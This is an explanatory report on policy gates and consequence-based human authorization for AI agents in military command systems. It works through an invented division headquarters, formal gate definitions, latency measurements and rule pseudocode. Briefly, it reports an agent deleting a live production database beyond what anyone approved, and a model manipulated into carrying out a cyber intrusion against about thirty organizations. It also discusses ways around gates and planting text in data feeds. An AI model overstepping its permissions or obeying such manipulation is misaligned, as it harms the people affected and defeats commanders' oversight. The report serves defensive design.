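# Policy checks and consequence-based authorization for AI agents in military command systems

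## Military command systems and the agents now entering them

Military commanders direct their forces through a command system, which consists of staff, procedures, radios, networks and a growing amount of software. By late 2026, parts of the United States military had begun adding AI agents to this software. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer for someone to read, an agent with the right tools can turn a sensor, move a unit or submit a strike request to an officer. Keeping an agent within the limits its commander intends is both a legal and an engineering problem. Three safeguards recur in the proposals: a check on each proposed action just before it runs, a required level of human authority that rises with the consequences of the action, and limits on what one agent may trigger in another.

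### Command and control

Command and control is the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from American doctrine and stresses the distinction between command and control. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, such as an order to hold a river line until Thursday and keep the bridge standing. Control adjusts those conditions as events unfold, as when an operations officer sends a company to meet an enemy that has appeared at an unwatched ford. The definition does not specify who or what performs each function, so one can describe a program as doing control work before settling whether doctrine allows it.

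Much military thinking about speed goes back to John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the side that cycles faster gains the advantage. Richard and colleagues object that the loop follows a single decision-maker and leaves out who must authorize what and how levels of command deal with each other. They instead use Alberts and Hayes's scheme, which describes any command arrangement by who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what. Agents change all three, often without anyone in the organization choosing to change them. An agent that selects its own sources, for instance, partly determines what the commander sees.

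### How text becomes an effect

Until about 2022, most systems built on large language models took in text and returned text. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe the systems that followed, which run in a loop of reasoning, action and observation until they reach a goal or a person steps in. The model still produces only text, so the agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for a piece of software to do something.

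An agent might be given the goal of finding rocket launchers north of a river. The model receives the goal, a list of the available tools and the results so far. It produces a short block of text in a fixed format, such as the name `point_camera` followed by a drone number, a pair of coordinates and a duration. An ordinary program called the orchestrator recognizes the format and passes the values to the drone's control software, along with a credential that entitles the caller to use it. The control software turns the camera and returns a status line. The orchestrator adds that line to the text the model reads next, then runs the model again to repeat the loop.

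The same text in a written report would not have moved anything. It takes effect only through the orchestrator and the credential. Because both are outside the model, designers can add a policy gate, a component outside the agent that every proposed action must pass before it runs.

An orchestrator can also delegate part of the job to other agents and keep a memory between sessions. Richard and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do to reach a broad goal, and that the limits on its actions often stay vague when a commander gives it only the goal. They based these conclusions on reasoning from the properties of agents, 240 published testing practices (mostly American, British and NATO) and a dozen interviews. They did not test agents in a command post.

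### An invented headquarters

Militaries publish little about how agents work inside a real headquarters, so the examples here come from an invented one. It belongs to a division defending a river line. The division's commander has an operations officer, an intelligence officer, a legal adviser and a fires officer, who coordinates artillery and air strikes. The staff runs three agents. The surveillance agent tasks sensors, the allocation agent reassigns units and the fires agent prepares strike requests.

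The first two resemble scenarios that Richard and colleagues wrote for their analysis. In one, a system queries the radars and aircraft of a naval task group to fill gaps in the shared picture. In another, a system tracks the readiness of units across a theater and proposes new assignments to the commander as units finish tasks or take losses. The invented division's allocation agent goes further, because it has a tool that can send the order as well as propose it.

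Five actions will serve as samples.

| Action | Agent | What the tool call does | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Surveillance | Retrieves the past day's vehicle sightings near the bridge | Nothing moves, though the result shapes the agent's next steps |
| Re-aiming a drone camera | Surveillance | Turns the camera of an unarmed drone from the east road to a wood | The east road goes unwatched |
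| Moving a maintenance unit | Allocation | Orders a repair company to a site 15 kilometers west | Repairs stop for most of a day; the company can drive back |
| Reassigning the screening unit | Allocation | Pulls a reconnaissance squadron away from the front of the main force | The main force loses its early warning |
| Strike request near a hospital | Fires | Submits a request to strike a rocket launcher 300 meters from a hospital | If the strike goes ahead, people may die |

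A screening unit is a light force posted ahead of the main body, or beside it, to spot the enemy early. Losing it for an hour may make no difference or may lose the battle, depending on where the enemy is. Yet the five calls look almost the same. Each consists of a tool name and a few values, and nothing in the format marks the order to the squadron as more serious than the order to the repair company.

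### Authority, permission and the person in the loop

Authority is the legal and organizational right to decide, and only people hold it. Permission is what the software will let an agent do at a given moment without new human input. An authorization connects the two. It is a grant, by a rule or a person, that lets a specific action run under stated conditions.

In a headquarters run by people, authority and permission usually go together. A captain with no authority over the reconnaissance squadron would have to persuade its commander to obey, and would probably fail. With software, nobody has to be persuaded. Suppose the division commander wants the allocation agent to move only repair and supply units, but the tasking system has a single setting that covers every unit in the division, and an administrator switches it on. The agent now has permission to pull the screen away from the main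 force, although nobody with the authority to approve this has done so. An agent can also have authority without permission. The commander may authorize the surveillance agent to re-aim any drone while the control software accepts its calls for only two, which is safer but could still cause the division to miss an important sighting.

Civilian companies have already run into the first kind of gap. In an interview for Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live production database. The agent's credentials evidently allowed the deletion, though it is hard to believe that any manager had approved it.

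With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it runs. With a human on the loop, the action runs without prior approval, but a person may intervene. C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) makes the same distinction between a soldier who makes the final decision and one who oversees the process. If the person does not respond because they are asleep, busy or cut off, the action is blocked when they are in the loop but goes ahead when they are on it.

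On-the-loop oversight therefore works only if a person can notice an action, decide to stop it and do so before it takes effect. Suppose this takes an officer 40 seconds. An order to the reconnaissance squadron arrives in one second, but if the vehicles need ten minutes to get moving, the officer can still cancel it. The drone camera turns in three seconds. The officer can turn it back, but it will have missed anything that crossed the east road in the meantime. Writing about such cases for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli concludes that when an action finishes before anyone could have intervened, the commander is accountable for a decision he or she did not make.

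### Announcements and actual use

The most prominent program is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Lumbra and Palantir, whose software already underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the network will first be used for decision-making and predictive targeting, and the longer-term aim is a common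 network of agents so that each unit doesn't have to build its own.

Officials state in the release that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and they promise rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. Both assurances come from the program's owner, and the release contains no test results. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the January 2026 strategy behind the project gave it a wider scope, from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The two descriptions are consistent as long as a person approves every target and that approval does not become a formality.

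The difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters because doctrine is moving toward the latter, in which a person monitors actions that AI initiates. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised principles for choosing targets but did not publish them. Bloomberg reporters who read the document found that it describes current practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is evidence of intent, not present use. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

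Actual use is easier to find in less dramatic work such as network operations, where Army Cyber Command is expanding its use of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A Defense Department security official with no direct tie to Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that staff could build their own. The official was enthusiastic but thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is one unnamed person's view, but if it is roughly right, the agents that most need limits may be small ones that are never publicly announced.

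Solicitations call for more caution because the tools they describe may not exist. The Army has sought a cyber tool, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that would find targets on an enemy network, copy itself to nearby devices and then erase itself. According to the project page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", Help Net Security reported, citing documents that The Intercept uncovered. It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

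The planned U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command is at an even earlier stage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as a four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set deadlines of January 7, 2027, for a commander nominee and October 1, 2027, for initial operational capability. It also says that a new combatant command needs authorization in statute. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, by lawyers in National Law Review, argues that the president could create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the commander would need Senate confirmation and the special budget powers might need legislation. Support in Congress looked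 weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command would deal with drones and robots more than with staff software, so it would affect agents indirectly, by greatly increasing the number of machines that an agent's tool call could move if the command succeeds.

Richard and colleagues write that several militaries are developing comparable systems or may soon do so. In one published design, from Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, Braga and colleagues propose an orchestrator that splits a commander's request among specialized agents, each with a restricted set of tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. Autonomy also varies with the kind of work. An agent doing administrative work may query logistics data freely, while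 one close to the fighting may only alert and suggest. The proposal is a concept with no prototype.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

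The directive governs how weapons are reviewed and does not ban any type, contrary to a common belief that a Lawfare article set out to correct. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that there are plans for realistic testing, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

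In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days of June 5, followed by yearly reviews. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid revision, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline was September 3, but as of early December there seems to be no public sign of a reissued directive, so the 2023 text remains the reference point.

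That text covers little of what happens in the invented headquarters. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the database query, the unarmed drone's camera or the move of the repair company. On a plain reading, it also does not cover the order that strips the main force of its screen. Only the strike request comes close to being covered, and even there the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to cue potential targets to operators and rank selected ones, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which it says would require a new definition.

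The Pentagon also has broader guidance on responsible AI, but it is less binding. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample of the more than 300 AI projects under way, and some of the ten were in early stages. The director of the review noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

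Oktenli complains that, for the weapons it does cover, the directive "describes a requirement without supplying a mechanism". This is slightly too harsh, because the directive does contain something like a rule for the moment of action. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intend must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the glossary does not define appropriate human judgment, though it defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, told C4ISRNET that it laid out a process for reviewing weapons without settling the policy on human control, and the 2023 text still relies on the word "appropriate".

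The larger mismatch is in scale. Senior officials review a type of weapon before development and again before fielding, but an agent in a headquarters may propose hundreds of actions in a day, some harmless and some grave. When officials approve the system as a whole, they do not decide which of those actions should run at night when the operations officer is out of contact. The directive leaves program offices and their contractors to work out which component stops an action, and on what grounds.

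## How a policy gate checks an action before it runs

A policy gate is one component that could stop an action. It returns one of three decisions for each proposed action: permit (run now), hold (wait for something further) or deny (do not run). Engineers usually build it in two parts, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes. A policy decision point makes the decision from the rules and the facts. A policy enforcement point on the path to a protected system, such as a gun, carries out the decision, but it cannot stop a request that reaches that system by another path.

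Several other safeguards do part of this job. Training a model to show restraint makes the fires agent less likely to propose a strike near a hospital, but it cannot stop a proposal the model has already produced. A filter on the reports and messages that reach the model has the same limit. Under per-session access, an administrator approves the agent's account in the morning and every call that day goes through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that nobody knows at the time of approval which calls the agent will make. Review after the fact helps investigators, but it comes too late to stop a strike.

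*Tether* (2026) reports that many commercial products use a second language model to review an agent's commands before they run. This reviewer is harder to classify because it checks commands at the same point as a policy gate, but its answer can change from one run to the next, and text written to fool the first model may also fool the second.

### A strike request near a hospital

Suppose the invented division has two rules. The fires officer must approve every strike, and the legal adviser must also review any strike within 500 meters of a protected site. The fires agent has found a rocket launcher 300 meters from a hospital. Its model produces a tool call, `request_strike`, with the launcher's track number, a grid reference, a munition type, a time window and a one-sentence justification. The orchestrator has no valid credential for the division's fires system, the software that passes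 missions to the guns, so it sends the call to the gate.

The gate first converts the call to a standard form. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes this step in detail for a gate meant for civilian business software. The form has seven fields: actor, target, operation, resource, parameters, blast radius (how much the action could affect) and context. "Target" here means the system the agent acts on, so the fires system goes in that field and the launcher under "resource". The gate replaces synonyms such as "engage" and "strike" with one verb, puts the fields in a fixed order and drops the justification. It then computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any value in the form changes.

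Coordinates need particular care. The Modern War Institute's *Torrence Coalition Fires Quick Reference* (2025), a card for coalition artillery, requires operators to stop and convert any British or local national grid to the common WGS-84 system, then check two points against a paper map. Reading a point in the wrong system can shift it by 100 meters or more, which matters when the hospital is 300 meters away. Errors can easily get into such rules, too. The card gives the precision of an eight-digit grid reference as 100 meters, but the correct figure is 10.

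The conversion works because `request_strike` has named fields with known meanings. An agent working on computer networks may instead type commands into a terminal, which gives the gate much less information. *Tether* points out that earlier monitors assumed structured calls with explicit targets, while the effect of a terminal command can be ambiguous.

Next the gate collects the facts its rules need: which authorizations the fires agent holds, which rules of engagement are in force, what lies near the grid reference, whether friendly aircraft are crossing the path of the shells, and which approvals are on file. It finds the hospital on the no-strike list, the military's register of sites that forces must not attack, and calculates the 300-meter distance itself, ignoring any distance the agent reported.

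The gate applies the rules to these facts and holds the request, because the launcher is inside the 500-meter ring and neither officer has given approval yet. A gate that could only permit or deny would have to decide immediately. *Kairos* (2026) argues that such a gate must err toward either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks, since authorization often depends on facts that are unavailable at that moment. Holding the request allows time to get them. If the gate later refuses a held action, it must also tell the agent, which may otherwise plan its next step as if the launcher were gone.

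If both officers approve, their approvals become part of the facts on file, and the gate in Fatmi's design evaluates the request again before releasing it. A friendly aircraft that has since entered the area would therefore still stop the request. The gate now returns permit if both approvals cover this exact request and every other condition still holds. It would return deny if the grid reference fell inside the hospital grounds, if the fires agent had no authorization to request strikes in that sector, or if either officer refused.

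When the gate permits a request, it issues a signed token that contains the request's fingerprint, and the fires system accepts only requests that carry a matching token. If the agent changes the grid reference after approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the request fails. The token also needs an expiry, because the facts may change before the guns fire. The gate records the request's fingerprint, the version of the rules, a fingerprint of the facts, its decision and the time. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so any later tampering is detectable. After an incident, investigators can run the same request against stricter rules without running the model again.

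Artillery has had a similar check, a hold for coordination, for thirty years. *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes Army and Marine Corps software that had just finished its initial operational test with the 1st Cavalry Division. In Hughes's scenario, a missile's path would violate an air corridor. The operator sees an amber warning and presses "OK", which sends a message to a liaison team that coordinates with the air operations center. An operator there clicks a handshake icon and approves or denies the request, and an approved mission goes on to the firing unit. The designers planned for the process to run with no operator intervention at the headquarters that received the target. Hughes was describing a design and gave no performance figures.

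### Two formal definitions

Fatmi writes the gate as a function of three inputs, where A is the action in standard form, P is the set of policies and S is the state of the system, including any approvals:

B(A, P, S) → {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

Exec(A) ⟺ B(A, P, S) = PERMIT

DEFER corresponds to hold. The second line means that an action runs if and only if the answer is PERMIT. The protection comes from the "only if" half, which blocks any action without a PERMIT, while the "if" half can fail in practice, such as when the radio is down. The function must also be deterministic, meaning the same A, P and S always give the same answer.

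If the gate crashes or lacks a fact it needs, the action does not run. Fatmi gives the result as DENY in one passage and as either DENY or DEFER in another. The difference would matter to a command post because someone has to resubmit a denied request, whereas a deferred one can resume when the link comes back.

Once an action has run, the gate marks its fingerprint as used and blocks repeats, so an agent that resends a request after losing the acknowledgment does not trigger the same strike twice. In a test with a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers, Fatmi found no double executions. Artillery officers sometimes want the same mission fired again, and the policies would have to allow for that explicitly.

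Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, define a function with more inputs and a richer result:

π(I, a, c, x, s) → {allow, deny, modify, approve} × Ω

For the strike request, I is the intent, such as stopping rocket fire on the bridge. The symbol a stands for the actor and its authority, here the fires agent and whatever authority the fires officer has delegated to it. The capability c is the battery that would fire, x is the current context, and s is the system state. The confusingly named outcome "approve" means that someone else must approve the action before it runs, so it corresponds to "hold".

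Ω is a possibly empty set of obligations attached to the outcome. For example, a gate could let the surveillance agent turn the drone's camera, with the obligation that the control software turn it back within ten minutes. This is useful, but something has to enforce the obligation after the gate allows the action. Faramesh has no counterpart to "modify", which looks risky for a strike. Changing the aim point or munition amounts to a new decision that nobody with authority has made, so it is safer to treat the modified request as a new proposal and evaluate it from the start.

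The larger difference is that Fatmi deliberately excludes the commander's intent to keep the gate's behavior predictable. A gate that checks intent could catch a strike that satisfies every other rule but has nothing to do with the commander's task. However, someone must state the intent in a form a program can compare, and if a model interprets it, the gate takes on some of the model's unreliability. Sharma and Shah propose an architecture but give no benchmarks, so there is no evidence yet on how well checking intent works.

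*Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents. The software chooses among nearly the same three answers (ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY) based on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy. It applies some absolute prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission cannot override them. Writing such rules for a military force is a separate and harder problem.

### The reference monitor on a command network

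The idea behind the gate is older than AFATDS, and it also came out of military command and control. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the U.S. Air Force on how people with different clearances could safely share one computer when any of them might be malicious. The central concept was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it must meet three conditions:

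- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the day to illustrate failure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. One could call the operating system itself the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze fully. An agent resembles the malicious user in Anderson's example, since it has legitimate access and may do harm with it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same three conditions to agents' actions.

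In old systems, it is hard to ensure that every action goes through the gate. Software that accepts commands from any logged-in user cannot distinguish a call the gate permitted from one that bypassed it. Some messages do not pass through software at all. In the first version of AFATDS, requests for close air support went to the air liaison officer by voice. Today an officer could read an agent's recommendation over the radio without a gate checking it, though a person would at least have chosen to pass it on.

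The usual remedy is to put an enforcement point in front of the old system and withdraw every other credential the agent could use. Anderson's report warned that a system not designed for security has little chance of being made secure later, and used the operating system of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System as an example. The warning applies somewhat less here, because the enforcement point has to control only the agents' route into the old system, not everything its human users do.

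Fatmi tested several ways around the gate, including calling a tool directly, using different client software and reusing an old token. None of the 10,000 attempts of each kind succeeded. But the tools in that test were built to require a token, and old military systems are not. Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 for normal operation, defining coverage as the share of attempts that did not end in an execution without a valid token. Taken literally, this means that seven in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that nothing can bypass the gate.

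Keeping the gate tamper-proof is difficult when several vendors share a network. The best public evidence is a September 2025 Army memo on a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. According to the memo, as reported by Reuters in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorized user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The platform also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment.

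Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. The Army's chief information officer said the process had helped find and mitigate the problems. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) later announced a shared data layer led by Anduril, with Palantir and Raft, after validation events with two divisions. The memo was about an early prototype, and the account of it does not mention AI agents, but a gate installed on that prototype would have run alongside code that nobody in the Army had examined.

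Anderson had already noticed a related weakness in networks. Computers tended to accept each other's messages as valid on the assumption that the sender was secure, so an attacker who controlled one might compromise all the rest. A gate on a command network therefore has to verify each request, even one from a trusted headquarters.

Whether a gate can be small enough to test fully depends on what counts as the gate. *Agenra* (2026) presents a decision core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code. Users still have to trust other parts without proof, including the layer that translates calls, the declarations of where data comes from, the verdicts of content scanners and the behavior of the tools. That outer part grows quickly. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) counted 149 fields to classify and 141 tests to write for just 24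 action endpoints. The first audit produced 18 findings, such as missing scopes for destinations and fields that accepted too much. A division has far more than 24 kinds of action, so its decision core could probably meet Anderson's condition while the gate as a whole could not.

The reference monitor design does not address broken links. Anderson assumed that other measures would identify users and protect communications. If the gate runs at headquarters and fails closed, a drone that loses contact cannot do anything new. The alternative is to put the enforcement point on the drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a fictional exercise in which a chip on a search-and-rescue drone tests every maneuver against the mission plan, with or without a link. The drone's authority lapses at limits written into the plan, but an order revoking it earlier cannot reach the drone until contact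 returns. Waiting for the link is usually right for a strike near a hospital, but a unit under missile attack may not have time to wait.

### Oktenli's argument for a check outside the model

Oktenli's Modern War Institute article, which faulted Directive 3000.09 for lacking a mechanism, proposes one and explains its placement. It argues that on-the-loop oversight can't stop an action that finishes before anyone can intervene, so only an automatic check can. This argument applies to the drone camera but not to the order to the reconnaissance squadron, which an officer still has time to cancel.

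Oktenli then argues that a safeguard inside the model shares the model's weaknesses, because whoever shapes the model's inputs can often change what it treats as permitted. The evidence is a cyberattack that an AI company disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked actor convinced a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations. One case proves that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. The attackers were also the model's users, whereas an enemy of the division would have to plant text in a report or data feed that the fires agent reads, which may be harder.

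The argument also assumes that an enemy will try to manipulate the AI system, as any military planner would expect, and that such manipulation cannot affect a check outside it. Someone might persuade the fires agent that the hospital is a barracks, but the gate would still check only the grid reference against the no-strike list. Oktenli concludes that the binding check belongs outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI system does not control, with the model's own restraint kept as a first layer. The operator would see one of four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

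The conclusion seems right, but the last premise is too strong. Moving the check outside the model protects it from persuasion only if its facts also come from a source that neither the agent nor the enemy can reach. Oktenli also warns that checking actions one at a time misses harm that builds up over a sequence, and moving the check does not by itself fix that.

### When the gate has the wrong facts

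The main objection to gates is that a gate applies its rules to whatever facts it has, and the agent or an enemy may have supplied them. If the surveillance agent's report is the only source for the launcher's position, an enemy who deceives that agent also deceives the gate.

Facts can also be missing or wrong without any deception. On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for 30 minutes, killing 42 people. No AI agent was involved, but a policy gate would face the same kinds of failure. *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* (Burns, 2016) reported that the hospital was on the no-strike list. The crew had taken off at short notice without loading the data. Someone emailed it to the aircraft in flight, but it did not arrive, and the sender did not check. The crew also mistook the hospital for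 an insurgent-controlled site about 400 meters away, according to the official summary from CENTCOM (2016), the U.S. command responsible for the region.

A gate with the no-strike list might not have prevented this. If it had checked the coordinates of the crew's intended target, a building about 400 meters from a hospital, it might have permitted the attack. To catch the error, it would have needed to check where the guns were actually pointing. A gate that blocked attacks when the list was missing would have stopped the crew until somebody loaded the data or overrode the gate. The military's remedy was to load the no-strike database onto aircraft before takeoff, so that crews depend less on communications in flight.

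One reply to the objection is to restrict where facts may come from. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a conceptual book from IBM France with no measurements, Goujon (2026) says the guarantee holds only if every path has an enforcement point, the keys are intact and the executed act is identical to the verified one. Goujon also requires attested inputs, which are facts that come with proof of their origin. A signature can show which sensor sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the object in the picture is a launcher or a plywood decoy.

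Designers can also make the origin of a request part of the rule. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy can depend on which model call produced a message, which exchange between agents initiated an action and which approvals support it. The division could then hold any strike request whose target position comes from a single source. Approvals have the same weakness as other facts. *Agenra* acknowledges that its monitor checks whether an approval exists, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

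None of this fully answers the objection, because a gate guarantees only that an action follows the rules given the facts on file. But an enemy who might get past the model with a well-written paragraph must corrupt a particular database, key or sensor to get past the gate, and the staff can list these targets in advance and guard them.

### Delay and overhead

The published measurements all come from civilian software running on ordinary computers and servers. *aiAuthZ* (2026) timed a gateway that runs on a different machine from the agent. *Connection Escrow* (2026) holds each outgoing network connection until a separate verifier allows or blocks it. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed individual checks and record-keeping in a working product, and *CATP* (2026) measured a gate that starts a new process for every call. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) compared plain rules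 with rules that also call Presidio, a scanner for personal data.

| Source | What it timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | Evaluation plus two encrypted database writes | 0.006 to 0.030 ms |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* | Evaluation of rules alone | 0.038 ms on average |
| Fatmi | Conversion, evaluation and record | 2.24 ms median; 9.61 ms at the 95th percentile |
| *Persona-Execution Separation* | A single check or record in the product | 1.27 to 8.87 ms median, without human approval time |
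| *Connection Escrow* | One held connection | 4.3 ms median; 32 ms with 16 agents at once |
| *CATP* | Whole checking process | About 60% over the no-policy baseline; 4.3 calls per second |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* | Rules plus the personal-data scanner | About 2,400 ms on average |

Most of these delays are tiny next to the model's thinking time, which *ActPlane* (2026) puts at 2 to 10 seconds per turn. ActPlane's operating-system-level checks added 1.9% to the time taken to replay an agent's tool actions when no rule was triggered. The scanner figure is rough, because adding another scanner to the same setup unexpectedly made it faster, and the paper treats that combined result as preliminary.

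Gates can also help agents complete tasks. In a civilian benchmark, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small deterministic checks could raise an agent's completion rate by blocking silent errors that would have made a task unrecoverable.

The gate spends most of each check collecting and verifying facts. In *Connection Escrow*, evaluating the policy took 24 microseconds of the 4.3-millisecond total, and most of the rest went to network traffic, signatures and working out which program had made the request. *aiAuthZ* cites 53 milliseconds for a rival system that queries a cloud registry. If the gate consults a language model, that adds a model call to every decision, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes.

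On a battlefield network these lookups could be far slower. Suppose the gate has to fetch five facts, one after another, over a satellite link with a 600-millisecond round trip. That takes three seconds, which hardly matters for a strike request that two officers have to read, but doubles the time from decision to effect for the drone camera. Keeping local copies of the facts would cut the delay back to milliseconds, but the gate would then be using older information.

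## Turning military rules into conditions a machine can check

A policy gate can apply only the rules that someone has written as conditions on facts it can look up. Military rules usually reach a headquarters as prose in treaties, orders and annexes, and their authors expect officers to fill in what the text leaves out. Some of these rules convert to code almost word for word, while others do not convert at all, and a single paragraph of an order can contain both kinds.

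Richard and colleagues conclude that existing test methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. As the methods mature, they may support narrower claims, such as that software enforces certain constraints while an agent runs. The evidence for such constraints comes almost entirely from civilian software, household robots and self-driving cars.

### Limits, estimates and judgments

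The request to strike a rocket launcher 300 meters from a hospital falls under very different kinds of rules, of which fixed limits are the easiest to write.

```
RULE no_strike_list
WHEN   request_strike
IF     the list is missing or over 24 hours old        THEN hold
IF     the target point is inside a listed boundary    THEN deny
```

A program can compare a point with a boundary and get the same answer every time. The first condition is meant for cases like Kunduz, where the crew took off without the list.

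Other rules depend on an estimate. The numbers here are invented.

```
RULE civilian_distance
WHEN   request_strike
LET    d = estimated distance from target to nearest civilians
LET    e = margin (civilians are closer than d - e in 1 case in 20)
IF     the estimate is over 10 minutes old    THEN hold
IF     d - e < 200 meters                     THEN hold
```

Suppose a drone estimates that the nearest civilians are 260 meters away, with a margin of error of 40 meters. The cautious figure is 220 meters, so the request passes this rule. If smoke then obscures the camera and the margin grows to 80 meters, the cautious figure drops to 180 meters and the gate holds the request, even though nobody on the ground has moved.

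The code is as simple as before, but it contains policy choices that are easy to miss. If forty requests barely pass, civilians will be inside the 200-meter line in about two of them. An engineer who copies the margin from a sensor's data sheet has decided how much risk civilians should bear, probably without realizing it. The margin also covers only errors in locating people the sensors detected, not people they missed, such as a family in a cellar.

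Some rules require judgment. For example, the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

```
RULE proportionality
WHEN   request_strike
LET    harm = expected harm to civilians
LET    advantage = expected military advantage    -- in what unit?
IF     harm is excessive relative to advantage    -- above what ratio?
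THEN   deny
```

Software can at least attempt the line about harm, using the same sort of estimate as before. It can't check the next line this way, because the launcher's value depends on the commander's plan. Destroying it an hour before the division's reserves cross the bridge may save hundreds of soldiers, while destroying it the next day may achieve very little. No database holds that value. Even if one did, a program couldn't determine whether the harm was "excessive", because lawyers have never agreed on how many lives a given advantage justifies.

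A programmer could make the code run anyway by assigning 30 points to a launcher and 10 to each expected death. The code would return the same answer every time, but it would apply a different rule, because whoever chose the points would have made the proportionality judgment in advance, for launchers in general, without having seen this hospital or this battle.

```
IF     no authorized officer has judged this exact request    THEN hold
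IF     a fact the officer relied on has since changed         THEN hold
```

A person still makes the judgment.

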